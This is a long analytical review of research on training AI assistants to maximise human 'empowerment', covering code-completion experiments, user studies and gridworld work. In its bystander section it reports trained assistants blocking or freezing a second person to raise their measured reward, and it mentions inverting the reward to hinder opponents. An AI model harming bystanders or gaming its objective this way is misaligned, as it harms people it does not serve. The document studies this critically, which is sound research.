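| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 15.2% | 19.8% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 10.4% | 15.6% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 16.5% | 17.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 10.1% | 9.0% | 9.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.2% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
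| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 10.1% | 6.2% | 8.6% |

Empower has the highest pass rate in all six rows. SFT-RAND, which appears only in the results for Llama-3.3-70B, did no better than 15.6%.

In the first row, Empower beats the untrained model with a 10-token cap by 2 percentage points. If the two results came from separate samples of problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.7 points, so this lead could easily be chance. Both assistants faced the same problems, so a problem-by-problem comparison would be more sensitive, but the paper doesn't report one. In the second row, Empower beats SFT-20 by 18.5 points, more than seven times the standard error of that difference.

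The reported number of problems, 554, may be a misprint for 454. With one attempt per problem, no whole number of successes out of 554 rounds to 19.8%, but 90 out of 454 does. The standard errors also fit 454 problems. If 454 is correct, the narrow lead in the first row is 99 successes to 90.

Fine-tuning alone did not help. With Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer, SFT-20 did worse in all three rows than the same assistant model without fine-tuning. Training on a fixed length may be the reason, because the assistant learns to keep writing past choices it cannot predict. Empower trains on the same programs and differs only in where it cuts them, so its lead over the SFT assistants is good evidence that the stopping point matters. It is weaker evidence for the theory behind that stopping point, because Ellis and colleagues did not test simpler rules that also adapt to the code, such as stopping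 at the end of each line.

### Where the 192% comes from

The October 2025 abstract reports that Empower raised the simulated programmer's success rate by "an average of 192%" over an SFT baseline. The published tables don't support that average. Across the six rows, the average gain is 107% over SFT-20 and 99% over SFT-10.

The figure instead matches a single pair, with Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant and Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer. The rate for that pair rose from 9.7% to 28.2%, a gain of 191%, and rounding in the published rates could account for the remaining difference. This is the largest gain over SFT-10 or SFT-20 in the tables, but it depends on a baseline that fine-tuning had made much worse. The same model without fine-tuning reached 17.0%, and Empower's gain over that is 66%.

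It is fairer to compare Empower with the best baseline in each row, which gives gains of 10% to 151%, with an average of 69%. This is still a large improvement, but the simulated programmers failed more than 70% of the problems even with Empower's help.

The ICML 2026 abstract reports only the study with 18 real programmers. It omits the simulated programmers and the older 192% figure, which is still on the project page for *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*.

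### Counting the programmer's effort

A pass rate takes no account of how much work the programmer had to do. The share of suggestions that the programmer accepts is not a good measure of help either, since people can accept suggestions that turn out to contain bugs. Ellis and colleagues therefore introduced the discounted pass rate, which scores each problem as

$$\mathrm{DPR} = \mathbf{1}_{\text{correct}} \cdot \gamma^{\,\alpha \cdot \text{tokens read} \,+\, \beta \cdot \text{tokens written}}$$

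and averages the scores. The first factor is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. They set $\gamma = 0.999$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, so that writing a token costs as much as reading five. This $\gamma$ has nothing to do with the discount factor in effective empowerment.

Suppose a programmer writes 200 tokens, reads 400 tokens of suggestions, and ends up with a correct program. The score is $0.999^{140}$, or 0.87. If the assistant had produced 1,000 tokens of suggestions, the score would be 0.82. A failed program scores 0 no matter how much time or effort went into it.

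Empower had the highest discounted pass rate in all six combinations. In the narrow case it scored 0.176, compared with 0.162 for Base-10, and in the wide case it scored 0.208, compared with 0.066 for SFT-20.

Most of this advantage comes from solving more problems. Dividing the discounted pass rate by the plain pass rate gives the average score of the programs that worked. With Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, this average is 0.81 for Empower and 0.82 for Base-10, and Base-10 is slightly ahead in the other five combinations too. A working program therefore took the programmer no less effort with Empower than with short suggestions from an untrained model. This comparison may be unfair to Empower, because the extra problems it helped solve were probably harder and needed longer programs.

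Ellis and colleagues assumed these weights because writing is often harder than checking. That reasoning may suit a few tokens of boilerplate better than a large change. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 59% considered it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written.

### The missing comparisons

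Neither table reports results for the simulated programmer working alone, so it is unclear how much any of the assistants helped. As the programmer, Llama-3.3-70B accepted 32% of the suggestions from Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower, compared with 54% from Base-10, yet it solved nearly twice as many problems with Empower. The suggestions it accepted may have been more useful, or the other assistants may have introduced bugs while the Empower assistant interfered little. Ellis and colleagues point out that a low acceptance rate can occur with a high pass rate because the programmer is doing the work.

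In this set-up, a programmer who accepts none of the assistant's suggestions can write at most 500 tokens in 50 rounds. Some of the benefit of an assistant may come from avoiding that limit.

The paper also has no reward-inference baseline. It argues that assistants which learn from an inferred reward tend to finish tasks on their own when they should be helping the person, but its baselines are all untrained or trained to imitate. Beating imitation does not show that the method would beat reward inference, because in the house-building game, the assistant that inferred the player's goal also did much better than assistants based on imitation.

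*CollabLLM* (2025) describes the kind of method that could have served as a comparison. It simulates how a conversation might continue after each possible response, estimates how much the response helps in the long run, and uses that estimate as a reward for reinforcement learning. The resulting assistant tries to uncover what the user wants. A version for code completion would need to draw out the programmer's intentions through suggestions alone, or be allowed to ask questions. Empower's assistant neither draws out intentions nor asks questions, and when it can't predict the next token, it leaves the programmer to type it.

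Empower needs no simulated conversations or human ratings, so it is much cheaper to train than a method that uses them to infer rewards. This would be a real advantage even if reward inference worked somewhat better.

### Agents that write whole programs

By 2026, many programmers had moved from autocomplete to agents, which take a description of a task and edit files and run commands on their own. According to *Cursor's Third Era*, a Latent Space podcast episode about the code editor Cursor, the editor's users now use agents more than its autocomplete. Wu and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of developers using agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in April 2026, although the second survey was smaller.

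Ellis and colleagues expect their idea to carry over to agents. An agent could act automatically whenever the person would predictably have taken the same action, and hand back control when it can't tell what the person would do. This would require replacing the model that scores tokens with one that scores actions.

Such an agent might hardly ever stop. In the experiments, the scoring model could not see the problem, so it was uncertain about anything that depended on the program's purpose. An agent has the task description and often the whole codebase. With that information, a strong model would find most of a routine program predictable, so the threshold would let it write nearly everything. This would not be a problem by the measure of effective empowerment, because once the person has written the instructions, the code that follows from them carries little further information about what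 the person wants. But Empower would no longer behave like the assistant in the tests, and the person would influence the program almost entirely through the instructions.

The agent might also fail to stop where people want it to. Wu and colleagues asked developers when an agent should check in with them, and 57% chose moments when the instructions are ambiguous. A model should be uncertain at those moments, so Empower's rule would make the agent stop. But 65% wanted a check-in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code. Such a change can be entirely predictable, like the command to delete old records, and in that case the agent would go ahead. A designer could add a list of actions that always need approval, but would have to base it on knowledge of what matters to people, which a token's surprise does not provide.

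A single threshold would probably not suit everyone. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in their answers, and differences between kinds of work for only 2%. Letting each developer set their own $\eta$ would be simple, because that one number controls how readily the agent stops.

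Stopping also has a drawback when people supervise several agents at once, because each stop interrupts something else they are doing and they may not give the decision much thought. In Cursor's usage data, 87% of the most engaged users started a conversation with one agent while another was still running. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of agent action without looking at it closely. An agent that hands over a decision gives the person more influence only if the person then makes the decision.

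*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field has no principled way for agents to find the points where a person should be able to step in. Empower's threshold is a candidate. The paper also proposes scoring candidates by having experts divide a task at the points where they would want a say, then measuring how closely the agent's stopping points match. The metrics in Empower's simulated tests don't measure this agreement. They record whether the program worked, how often the programmer accepted a suggestion and how much text the programmer handled, so an assistant could do well on all of them while stopping where the programmer had nothing to decide.

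## Case: eighteen programmers try the assistant

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis and colleagues also report testing Empower with 18 people, 78% of whom would rather use it than an untrained assistant. The study didn't measure whether either assistant gave people more influence over the finished program.

### One problem, three attempts

Each participant got one of two Python problems at random. In Lava Trap, the program moves a player around a grid and prints the player's position after each command, or "Game Over" if the player steps into lava. In Special Keyboard, the program transforms typed characters according to unusual rules. For example, one key doubles every consonant until the user presses it again.

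Participants first spent up to 25 minutes on the problem alone. They then attempted the same problem with one assistant for up to 15 minutes and wrote down what they liked and disliked, before repeating the process with the other assistant. The order of the assistants was random. Participants knew them only as Assistant 1 and Assistant 2, and the researchers couldn't see which was which, so the study was double-blind.

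Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One was Empower with a threshold of 4 bits, and the other was Base-20, the untrained model with its suggestions cut off after 20 tokens. Ellis and colleagues chose this pair because people in a pilot study tended to prefer them. Neither assistant appears in the published simulated results, which used a threshold of 0.32 for Empower and either a 10-token cap or no cap for the untrained model. The study with eighteen programmers therefore doesn't test those results directly.

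Ellis and colleagues say Empower was popular because it completes only what is obvious. The higher threshold also fits poorly with this explanation, because it allowed the assistant that people liked far more guesswork than the one in the simulated tests.

### What the participants chose

At the end, participants ranked the two assistants on three questions, with no option for a tie. Multiplying each percentage by the sample size gives the number of people it represents.

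| Question | Chose Empower | One-sided p-value | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which would you most enjoy using in practice? | 14 of 18 (78%) | 0.015 | 0.031 |
| Which made more relevant suggestions? | 11 of 18 (61%) | 0.240 | 0.481 |
| Whose work did you have to delete less often? | 17 of 18 (94%) | 0.00007 | 0.00014 |

The published p-values match the one-sided column. A one-sided test gives the chance that at least 14 of 18 people would pick Empower if everyone chose by tossing a coin. A two-sided test also counts results that favour the baseline just as strongly. The two-sided test is more suitable here because people could easily have preferred the baseline.

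The preference for Empower narrowly passes the usual threshold of 0.05 either way. If one of the 14 had chosen the baseline, the two-sided p-value would have been 0.096. The 95% confidence interval for the share who prefer Empower runs from about 52% to 94%, so the true share could be anywhere from a slim majority to nearly everyone. A forced choice also counts a slight preference the same as a strong one.

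The ICML 2026 abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reports the same 18 participants and 78% figure, and mentions no further analyses. The paper's lay summary calls the work the first demonstration, to its authors' knowledge, that an AI assistant can be trained to empower a person in a real setting. This claim goes beyond the evidence because none of the three questions was about control.

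### Fewer suggestions, chosen better

The editor recorded what participants typed and which suggestions they accepted. The rows marked with an asterisk are calculated from the published averages.

| Measure | Empower | Base-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Share accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Accepted suggestions per person* | 17 | 21 |
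| Suggestions not accepted, per person* | 191 | 312 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Empower's acceptance rate was 31% higher, but people accepted fewer of its suggestions in total because it made far fewer. It spared each person about 120 unwanted suggestions, but also withheld about four that they would have accepted. Over a full 15 minutes, Base-20 made a new suggestion every 2.7 seconds on average, so people might understandably prefer an assistant that makes fewer.

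The published p-value for the difference in acceptance rates, 0.0002, is probably too small. A one-sided test that treats the roughly 9,700 suggestions as independent gives about this value. But the suggestions came from only 18 people, and someone who ignores one suggestion may well be more likely to ignore others. Comparing each person's two acceptance rates would have been safer.

The figures on deleted text are also less favourable to Empower than they look. People deleted 26% fewer characters per accepted suggestion with Empower than with Base-20, but Empower's suggestions were 47% shorter. If accepted suggestions were as long as the average suggestion, people deleted about 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% from Base-20. On the same assumption, each person would have kept about 570 characters from Empower and 1,430 from Base-20. Accepted suggestions may have been shorter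 than average, but the two totals would match only if Base-20's were half their usual length.

This matters because acceptance rates favour short suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that focusing heavily on acceptance could reward many short, simple completions in its Copilot assistant. The company now also tracks how many accepted characters stay in the code. By that measure, Base-20 may have been the more productive assistant, though a long suggestion takes longer to check and retained text isn't necessarily good code.

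Both acceptance rates are low by commercial standards. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) gives a rate of about 30% for the completion tool in JetBrains editors and 27.5% for Copilot in 2022. The comparison is rough because those tools can filter out weak suggestions before anyone sees them. The participants' assistant also had no information about which problem they were solving, so it couldn't predict a rule about doubled consonants until they started to write it.

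### Would any selective assistant have done as well?

If Base-20 used all 20 tokens, its suggestions averaged 4.1 characters per token, which is plausible for code. It therefore probably reached its cap almost every time and stopped wherever the cap fell. With a cap of 10 tokens, its suggestions would have averaged about 41 characters, close to Empower's 43.6. Comparing Empower with that assistant would have shown whether people liked where Empower stopped or only that it stopped sooner.

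The simulated tests give some reason to suspect that suggestion length matters. With the same Llama-3.1-8B model as the assistant, one simulated programmer accepted suggestions from the version with a 10-token cap much more often than Empower's, and the other accepted the two about equally often (65% and 67%). Programs written with Empower passed their tests far more often for both simulated programmers, but the human study has no equivalent result.

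A company can also train an assistant to be selective without any measure of influence. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the code editor Cursor trains its autocomplete on users' decisions to accept or reject suggestions. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion is worth

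$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the assistant should make a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying the two changes shows that users accepted about as many suggestions as before. In the Empower study, the same calculation gives an 18% drop.

The pattern of fewer but better suggestions is therefore weak evidence for the theory behind Empower. Empower's advantage is that it produces this pattern with less data. Jackson and colleagues relied on a service that handles over 400 million requests a day, while Empower needed only a few thousand finished programs and no record of which suggestions people accepted.

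### Liking an assistant and controlling the result

Because everyone solved the same problem three times, the study can't show whether either assistant made people faster or more successful. Participants had already spent up to 25 minutes on the problem before they used the first assistant. The order of the assistants was random, so this practice didn't consistently favour either one, but nobody attempted the problem without an assistant after the same amount of practice. Ellis and colleagues don't report how many programs passed their tests.

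Practice may also have affected what people liked. Someone who already has a plan has little use for a long suggestion that follows a different one. On the project page for *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, the researchers note that Base-20 often made wrong assumptions about what the user intended. Someone new to the problem might have found some of those assumptions useful as ideas.

The instructions for both problems also fixed the correct output for every input, so participants could choose how to write the program but not what it should do. This would have made it hard to detect an assistant that took over an important decision about the program's purpose.

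Other studies show that people can prefer an assistant that leaves them with less control. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe. The study compared an agent that edited the code directly with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Students using the agent produced more accurate programs but scored much lower on questions about their own code. They recognized that they understood the code less well but still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy to use.

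Balepur and colleagues then asked the students to add features, including a reset button, without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better, but only because they started from more complete programs. After adjusting for this difference, they did worse. A measure of influence taken while the agent was running would not have detected this loss.

Approval ratings have the same weakness outside programming. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI model Claude, looking for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements and personal decisions. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by whether people's beliefs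 are accurate and their choices reflect their values, not by mutual information, but their result is still a good reason not to treat a 78% preference as evidence of empowerment.

### Measuring influence with real people

Researchers have estimated influence in bits from human behaviour. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, measured how much people's commands revealed about what happened next, using 540,000 recorded time steps of people typing with their eyes, controlling simulated robots and playing a game. Their score is

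$$I(x_t; (s_t,s_{t+1})) = I(s_t;x_t) + I(x_t;s_{t+1} \mid s_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the person's command. The last term is the one-step influence that ESR and Empower also use. The first term is high when people respond consistently to each situation.

Reddy and colleagues added the first term of the combined score because influence alone doesn't distinguish a normal keyboard from one with its keys shuffled. Each key still produces a different letter, so each keystroke has the same influence, but a confused typist presses keys more randomly. That randomness can raise the ESR score, but it cancels out in the combined score because it lowers the first term by as much as it raises the limit on the second.

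The combined score had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with how well people did at their tasks. In a later experiment, where 12 people moved a cursor with a mouse whose directions had been rotated, the correlation was 0.87. This is better evidence than the three-model comparisons in EELMA's tests, but the result depended on how far ahead Reddy and colleagues measured influence. In Lunar Lander, a copilot that prevented crashes had to ignore many of the player's commands, so higher scores went with worse results when influence was measured one step ahead. The relationship reversed when they measured influence on the end of the game.

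A study of coding assistants would also need a long horizon, because the next state shows only what the person has just typed. The finished program is a better target because it excludes text the person later deleted.

*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) proposes a measure of this kind. It divides the information that the person's input gives about the output by the total information in the output. Suppose a finished program contains 200 bits of information according to a language model, but only 50 bits once the model has the person's input. The person then contributed 150 of the 200 bits, or 75%. Predictable code adds few bits, so an assistant could write most of the characters without reducing the person's share by much. But a bug the person typed by accident would also count as a contribution.

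To separate accidents from control, researchers need to know what each person was trying to do. They could randomly give each participant one of four versions of a problem, without showing the assistant which one. The versions and the finished programs would share 2 bits of information if every program matched its author's version, and none if the assistant led everyone to write the most common version.

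The study would still have to separately report the share of people who got the version they wanted, because the information can be high even when nobody succeeds, as with the rewired interface that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe. The success rate is also easier to estimate, because with only 18 people and four possible outcomes, chance alone would produce an apparent influence of roughly 0.4 bits.

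*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) used a known target in this way. Its assistant asks questions about vague requests, and the researchers measured how much closer 76 participants' answers brought the result to a reference. An assistant trained to ask better questions produced larger gains than the untrained one. Participants responded fewer times but read and wrote more text, and a success rate does not measure that extra reading and writing.

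Assigned goals are artificial, and much of the influence people want is over choices they haven't thought of yet. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) tested an assistant that asks programmers yes-or-no questions about the design of their code. Fourteen participants used both Aporia and the coding agent Claude Code on open-ended tasks, such as deciding who may see which papers in a conference system. The researchers counted the decisions participants made and asked who had made each of the main ones. They also had participants describe what their program did without looking at the code, then checked the descriptions against it.

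Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code. On average, 4.7% of the rules they described were wrong with Aporia, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the program carried out that decision only in part. It let those users open the papers' PDFs, though it hid the papers' other details.

The number of decisions alone can be misleading, because Aporia creates decisions by asking questions, and some participants found its questions too obvious or irrelevant. Checking descriptions against the code is more informative because it tests whether the code matches what people decided. Ellis and colleagues could use the same check with Empower, on a task where people have something to decide.

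## Case: a bystander in the same room

ESR rewards an assistant for one person's influence, but assistants often work around several people, and clearing a path for one can block another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, first posted in November 2025, Yang and colleagues simulated two people in a grid with movable boxes and trained an assistant to help only one of them. The other person lost influence in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the set-up.

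### Whose influence the reward counts

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* assumes a single human. Myers and colleagues say this is equivalent to maximizing the influence of everyone except the assistant, treated as one agent whose action combines all of their actions. The combined score does not depend on how influence is distributed among them. For two people, it is 4 bits whether each has 2 bits of independent influence or one has 4 bits and the other has none.

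The combined score can also differ from the sum of the individual ones. If two people each control one switch of the light described earlier, their combined influence is 1 bit, but neither has any influence alone.

Myers and colleagues note that ESR can easily be adapted to a single target person. The designer would give the networks only that person's actions and treat everyone else as part of the environment.

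Reversing the sign of the reward would be just as easy, and would train an agent to reduce someone's influence. Myers and colleagues imagine people using such an agent to handicap their political opponents. Like ESR's assistant, the agent would not need to know what its target wants, so it could hinder someone whose plans are secret. It could shut the person in, or make the results of their actions random, as on the slick ice.

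### Defining the harm

A bystander can lose influence without anyone intending it. Yang and colleagues measure this loss by comparing the trained assistant's policy, $\pi_R$, with a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_R)$$

Here $J_B$ is the discounted sum of the bystander's influence over an episode. If $D_B$ is positive, the assistant has disempowered the bystander. In the experiments, an episode lasts 50 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, so a loss of 0.1 bits at every step adds up to about 4 bits.

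The result depends on the baseline, which in the experiments is an assistant that acts at random. A random assistant sometimes blocks the bystander and sometimes clears their way, so the comparison doesn't show whether the bystander would have been better off with no assistant in the room.

### A theorem that counts losses twice

Yang and colleagues also try to prove when this harm occurs. They call an assistant's action a trade-off if, compared with the reference, it raises the user's expected total influence and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$. $\eta$ measures how much more often the trained assistant chooses trade-offs, added up over its discounted visits to each state. They state in Theorem 4.3 that the bystander ends up disempowered if $\eta\delta_B$ is larger than anything the bystander gains from the assistant's other actions. One special case is a bottleneck that the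 assistant controls, such as a narrow hallway.

The theorem fails in a simple example. Suppose both people start behind a locked door with no influence. The reference assistant never opens the door, but the trained assistant opens it at the first step. After that, the assistant chooses at each step which person will benefit more from the open doors at the next step. That person gets 2 bits of influence and the other gets 1. The trained assistant always favours the user, while the reference assistant would favour the bystander if the door were open.

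With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bystander gets a total of 9 bits from the trained assistant and none from the reference, so the trained assistant has helped them. But each decision to favour the user counts as a loss of 9 bits for the bystander, and the discounted number of these decisions is also 9. This gives a total loss of 81 bits, which exceeds the 9 bits that the bystander gains when the door opens, so the theorem wrongly implies that the assistant disempowered them.

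The mistake is that each loss of 9 bits already includes the losses from all the later decisions. If we calculate the gain or loss from each decision when the reference assistant takes over immediately afterwards, the losses add up to 8.1 bits and opening the door gains 17.1. The difference is 9 bits, the correct answer. The evidence that assistants disempower bystanders therefore has to come from the experiments.

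### The Disempower-Grid environments

Disempower-Grid is a set of small gridworlds with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each earn 1 point for reaching their own goal, which then moves to a random open square. Neither person's reward depends on the other's. In some versions, the assistant has a body and can push or pull the boxes next to it. In others, it has no body and can move any box in the grid.

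Yang and colleagues cite ESR but do not use its estimator. They estimate a person's influence by simulation:

1. Choose one of the person's possible actions.
2. Simulate that action many times while everyone else acts at random.
3. Let everyone, including the person, act at random until the third step, and record where the person ends up.
4. Repeat this for every possible action, then calculate the mutual information between the first action and the final position, with all first actions equally likely.

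The paper defines influence differently, using the policies that the people and the assistant actually follow. In the newest version of the paper, the simulated people use A*, an algorithm that finds a shortest path to a goal. The state includes the goals, so it determines what these people do unless the algorithm breaks ties at random. Without random tie-breaking, they would have no influence by the paper's definition, even in an open room.

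The simulation avoids this problem by ignoring where the people want to go. It measures how much control a person could have over the next few steps, so it is closer to AvE's score than to ESR's. It also ignores the assistant's habits, so it treats an assistant that always stands in a doorway as if it might move away.

### How helping the user traps the bystander

In one layout, boxes trap the user in a corner, and the bystander's way out is through a narrow hallway. The assistant pushes a box to the right, which frees the user but blocks the hallway. It could have freed the user just as well by stepping aside instead. It could also pull the box back afterwards, but never does, because its reward depends only on the user's influence.

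This can happen even when the two people's goals do not conflict. Yang and colleagues made 110 versions of the layout by moving the goals and the key that a person must collect before reaching a goal. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant could not push the box there.

Limiting the assistant's abilities did not solve the problem. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less, yet harmed the bystander about as much. Removing its body did not help either, since it could still block people with boxes.

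In another version, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it did so more often as training went on. Freezing the bystander can raise the user's measured influence because the bystander's unpredictable movements make the results of the user's actions less reliable. Suppose the user is equally likely to step through a doorway or stay put, and the bystander gets in the way half the time. The user's choice then has 0.31 bits of influence over where they end up. If the assistant freezes the bystander away from the doorway, the user's choice has 1 bit of influence.

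### Do goal-based assistants cause the same harm?

Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to help the user reach their goal. They call this "goal inference", but an appendix indicates that the assistant is given the goal. The table shows how often each assistant disempowered the bystander in randomly generated layouts. Each range covers four set-ups that differ in what the assistant can do.

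| What the assistant is rewarded for | Layouts in which the bystander lost influence |
|---|---|
| The user's influence | 27–56% |
| The user reaching their goal | 49–96% |

The harm therefore also occurs with goal-based assistants, and the highest figure, 96%, comes from an assistant that knew the user's goal. Both rewards leave out the bystander. The goal-based assistant may do more harm because it only has to keep one route clear, so it can leave boxes anywhere else. An influence-based assistant has a reason to keep all the squares around the user open, which can also help a nearby bystander. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

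An influence-based assistant has one additional reason to interfere. In the doorway example, freezing the bystander raises the assistant's reward even if the user doesn't want to go through the door. A goal-based assistant would gain from freezing the bystander only if the bystander could get in the user's way.

The percentages are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary rooms. The layout generator starts the user in a spot that boxes can close off, puts boxes around them, and places the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path. This gives the user little influence to lose and the bystander a clear path at the start. The simulated people also cannot ask the assistant to move a box back. ESR uses a different estimator, so its assistant could harm bystanders more or less often than these assistants did, although its reward also leaves bystanders out.

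### Counting both people

An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's influence. Yang and colleagues tried this in the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. They report that the new assistant increased the bystander's influence in 52% of the layouts and had no significant effect in the rest. An appendix to an earlier version of the paper gives different results, with an increase in 51 layouts (48%) and the bystander still disempowered in the other 55.

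The changes were small. In layouts where the bystander's influence increased, it was about 2% higher than with a random assistant. In the other layouts it was 0.6% lower, which was not significant.

With this protection, the user's reward was significantly lower than with the original assistant, and the bystander's was significantly higher. In the one layout that Yang and colleagues show in detail, both people still did better than with a random assistant. Whether the user's loss is acceptable depends on whether the assistant should serve only its user, a question that Yang and colleagues leave open.

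They also doubt that the method would scale to many bystanders, because the assistant would have to know what actions each one can take. ESR would also need a record of those actions, so an assistant would have to monitor bystanders to protect them.

### Giving more weight to people with less power

A sum can also favour taking everything from one person if someone else gains enough. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham propose a different way to combine several people's power:

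$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

Here $I_h$ is the power of person $h$ in bits, based on how many goals they could attain, and $\xi$ is a positive number that controls how much priority the formula gives to the people with the least power.

Suppose the user starts out trapped, while the bystander has 2 bits of power. The table compares five possible outcomes, with $\xi = 1$.

| Outcome | User | Bystander | Sum | $P$ |
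|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant does nothing | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 | −0.32 |
| It frees the user and traps the bystander | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 | −0.32 |
| It frees the user and partly blocks the bystander | 2 bits | 1 bit | 3 | 0.42 |
| It frees the user and leaves the bystander alone | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 | 1 |
| It gives the user far more options and traps the bystander | 5 bits | 0 bits | 5 | −0.04 |

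An assistant that counts only the user, or one that maximizes the sum, would choose the last row. An assistant that maximizes $P$ would free the user and leave the bystander alone. But if it could free the user only by partly blocking the bystander, it would do so, because the trapped user has more to gain than the bystander has to lose.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of requirements. One is that a person who has the same power in two situations should not affect which situation ranks higher, so $P$ must depend on a sum with one term for each person. Another is that delaying everyone's goals equally should not change the ranking. Such a delay subtracts the same number of bits from everyone's power, so each person's term must be linear or exponential in their power.

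A linear term gives the ordinary sum. Heitzig and Potham rule it out by requiring that some losses be too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset. This is possible only if each person's term has an upper limit, so that extra power eventually adds almost nothing.

With $\xi = 1$, if two people have 1 bit each, no gain to one can make up for reducing the other to zero. The formula is more permissive in larger groups. If three people have 1 bit each, it allows the assistant to take away one person's last choice once the other two have more than 2 bits each. $\xi$ must be at least $\log_2(k+1)$ to rule this out however much $k$ other people gain, which is about 6.7 for 100 other people.

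Smaller losses are easier to make up for. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier paper on the same approach, Heitzig and Potham (2025) consider people who each have many options. With $\xi = 1$, the assistant can take one option from someone if it gives at least two to a person with the same number of options, or at least five to a person with twice as many.

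The designer still has to decide whom to include in $P$. Each additional person lowers $P$, however powerful they are. For example, $P$ is 2 when a user with 2 bits is alone and falls to 1.83 when a bystander with 5 bits joins them. An assistant that counted only the people currently in the room could therefore raise $P$ by getting the bystander to leave.

Neither paper tests the formula on a group. The 2026 paper contains no experiments, and the gridworld in the 2025 paper has only one human. Replacing $I_h$ with ESR's estimates would also cause a problem, because the formula gives the most weight to whoever has the lowest score. With ESR, that could be someone who is free to go anywhere but takes the same route every day. The assistant might then try to make that route less predictable and neglect a person who is partly trapped.

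## Case: influence over things the person does not want

An assistant can increase a person's influence without helping them get anything they want, even when no one else is involved. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues (November 2026) distinguish between how much a person's actions affect the world, how much the result reveals about the person's goal, and how likely the person is to reach that goal. They prove that reliable success requires both of the first two, but that a person can have a great deal of either and never succeed.

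### From success to influence

Suppose a person has a goal $G$, drawn from $N$ equally likely goals, and acts for a fixed number of steps from a starting state $s$, producing a sequence of states $\xi$. Goal revelation, $I(G;\xi \mid s)$, is how much an observer learns about the goal by watching those states. The observer learns 2 bits if the person wants to reach one of four rooms and walks straight to it, but nothing if the person wanders in the same way whatever their goal.

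Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G;\xi \mid s) \;\le\; I(\mathbf{A}\to\xi \mid s) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}(s)$$

Capacity is on the right, in a version that lets the person react to each new state. Directed information is next to it. It adds up, over all steps, how much the person's actions so far reveal about the next state, given the earlier states. Capacity is the maximum of directed information over all possible behaviours, so it is at least as large. Goal revelation cannot exceed directed information, because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions.

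On the left, $B(s)$ is the least revelation that a given success rate allows. If people usually get what they pursue, an observer can guess the goal by seeing which one came about. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts the error rate of such guesses into a minimum amount of information. When no outcome satisfies two goals and the average success rate $c$ is at least $1/N$,

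$$B = \log_2 N - h(1-c) - (1-c)\log_2(N-1)$$

where $h(x)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $x$. Two goals with a 90% success rate give a minimum of 0.53 bits.

ESR estimates effective empowerment, which is most like directed information because both depend on what the person actually does. A high value is compatible with revelation and success but guarantees neither.

### The toggle board

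In one counterexample, a person stands in a hub with doors to four rooms and a board of seven switches. They want to be in one particular room and do not care about the switches. At each of three steps, they can try a door, flip a switch or wait, so they have 12 possible actions. Anyone who enters a room stays there. The assistant can make the doors work and freeze the switches, or make the switches work and lock the doors.

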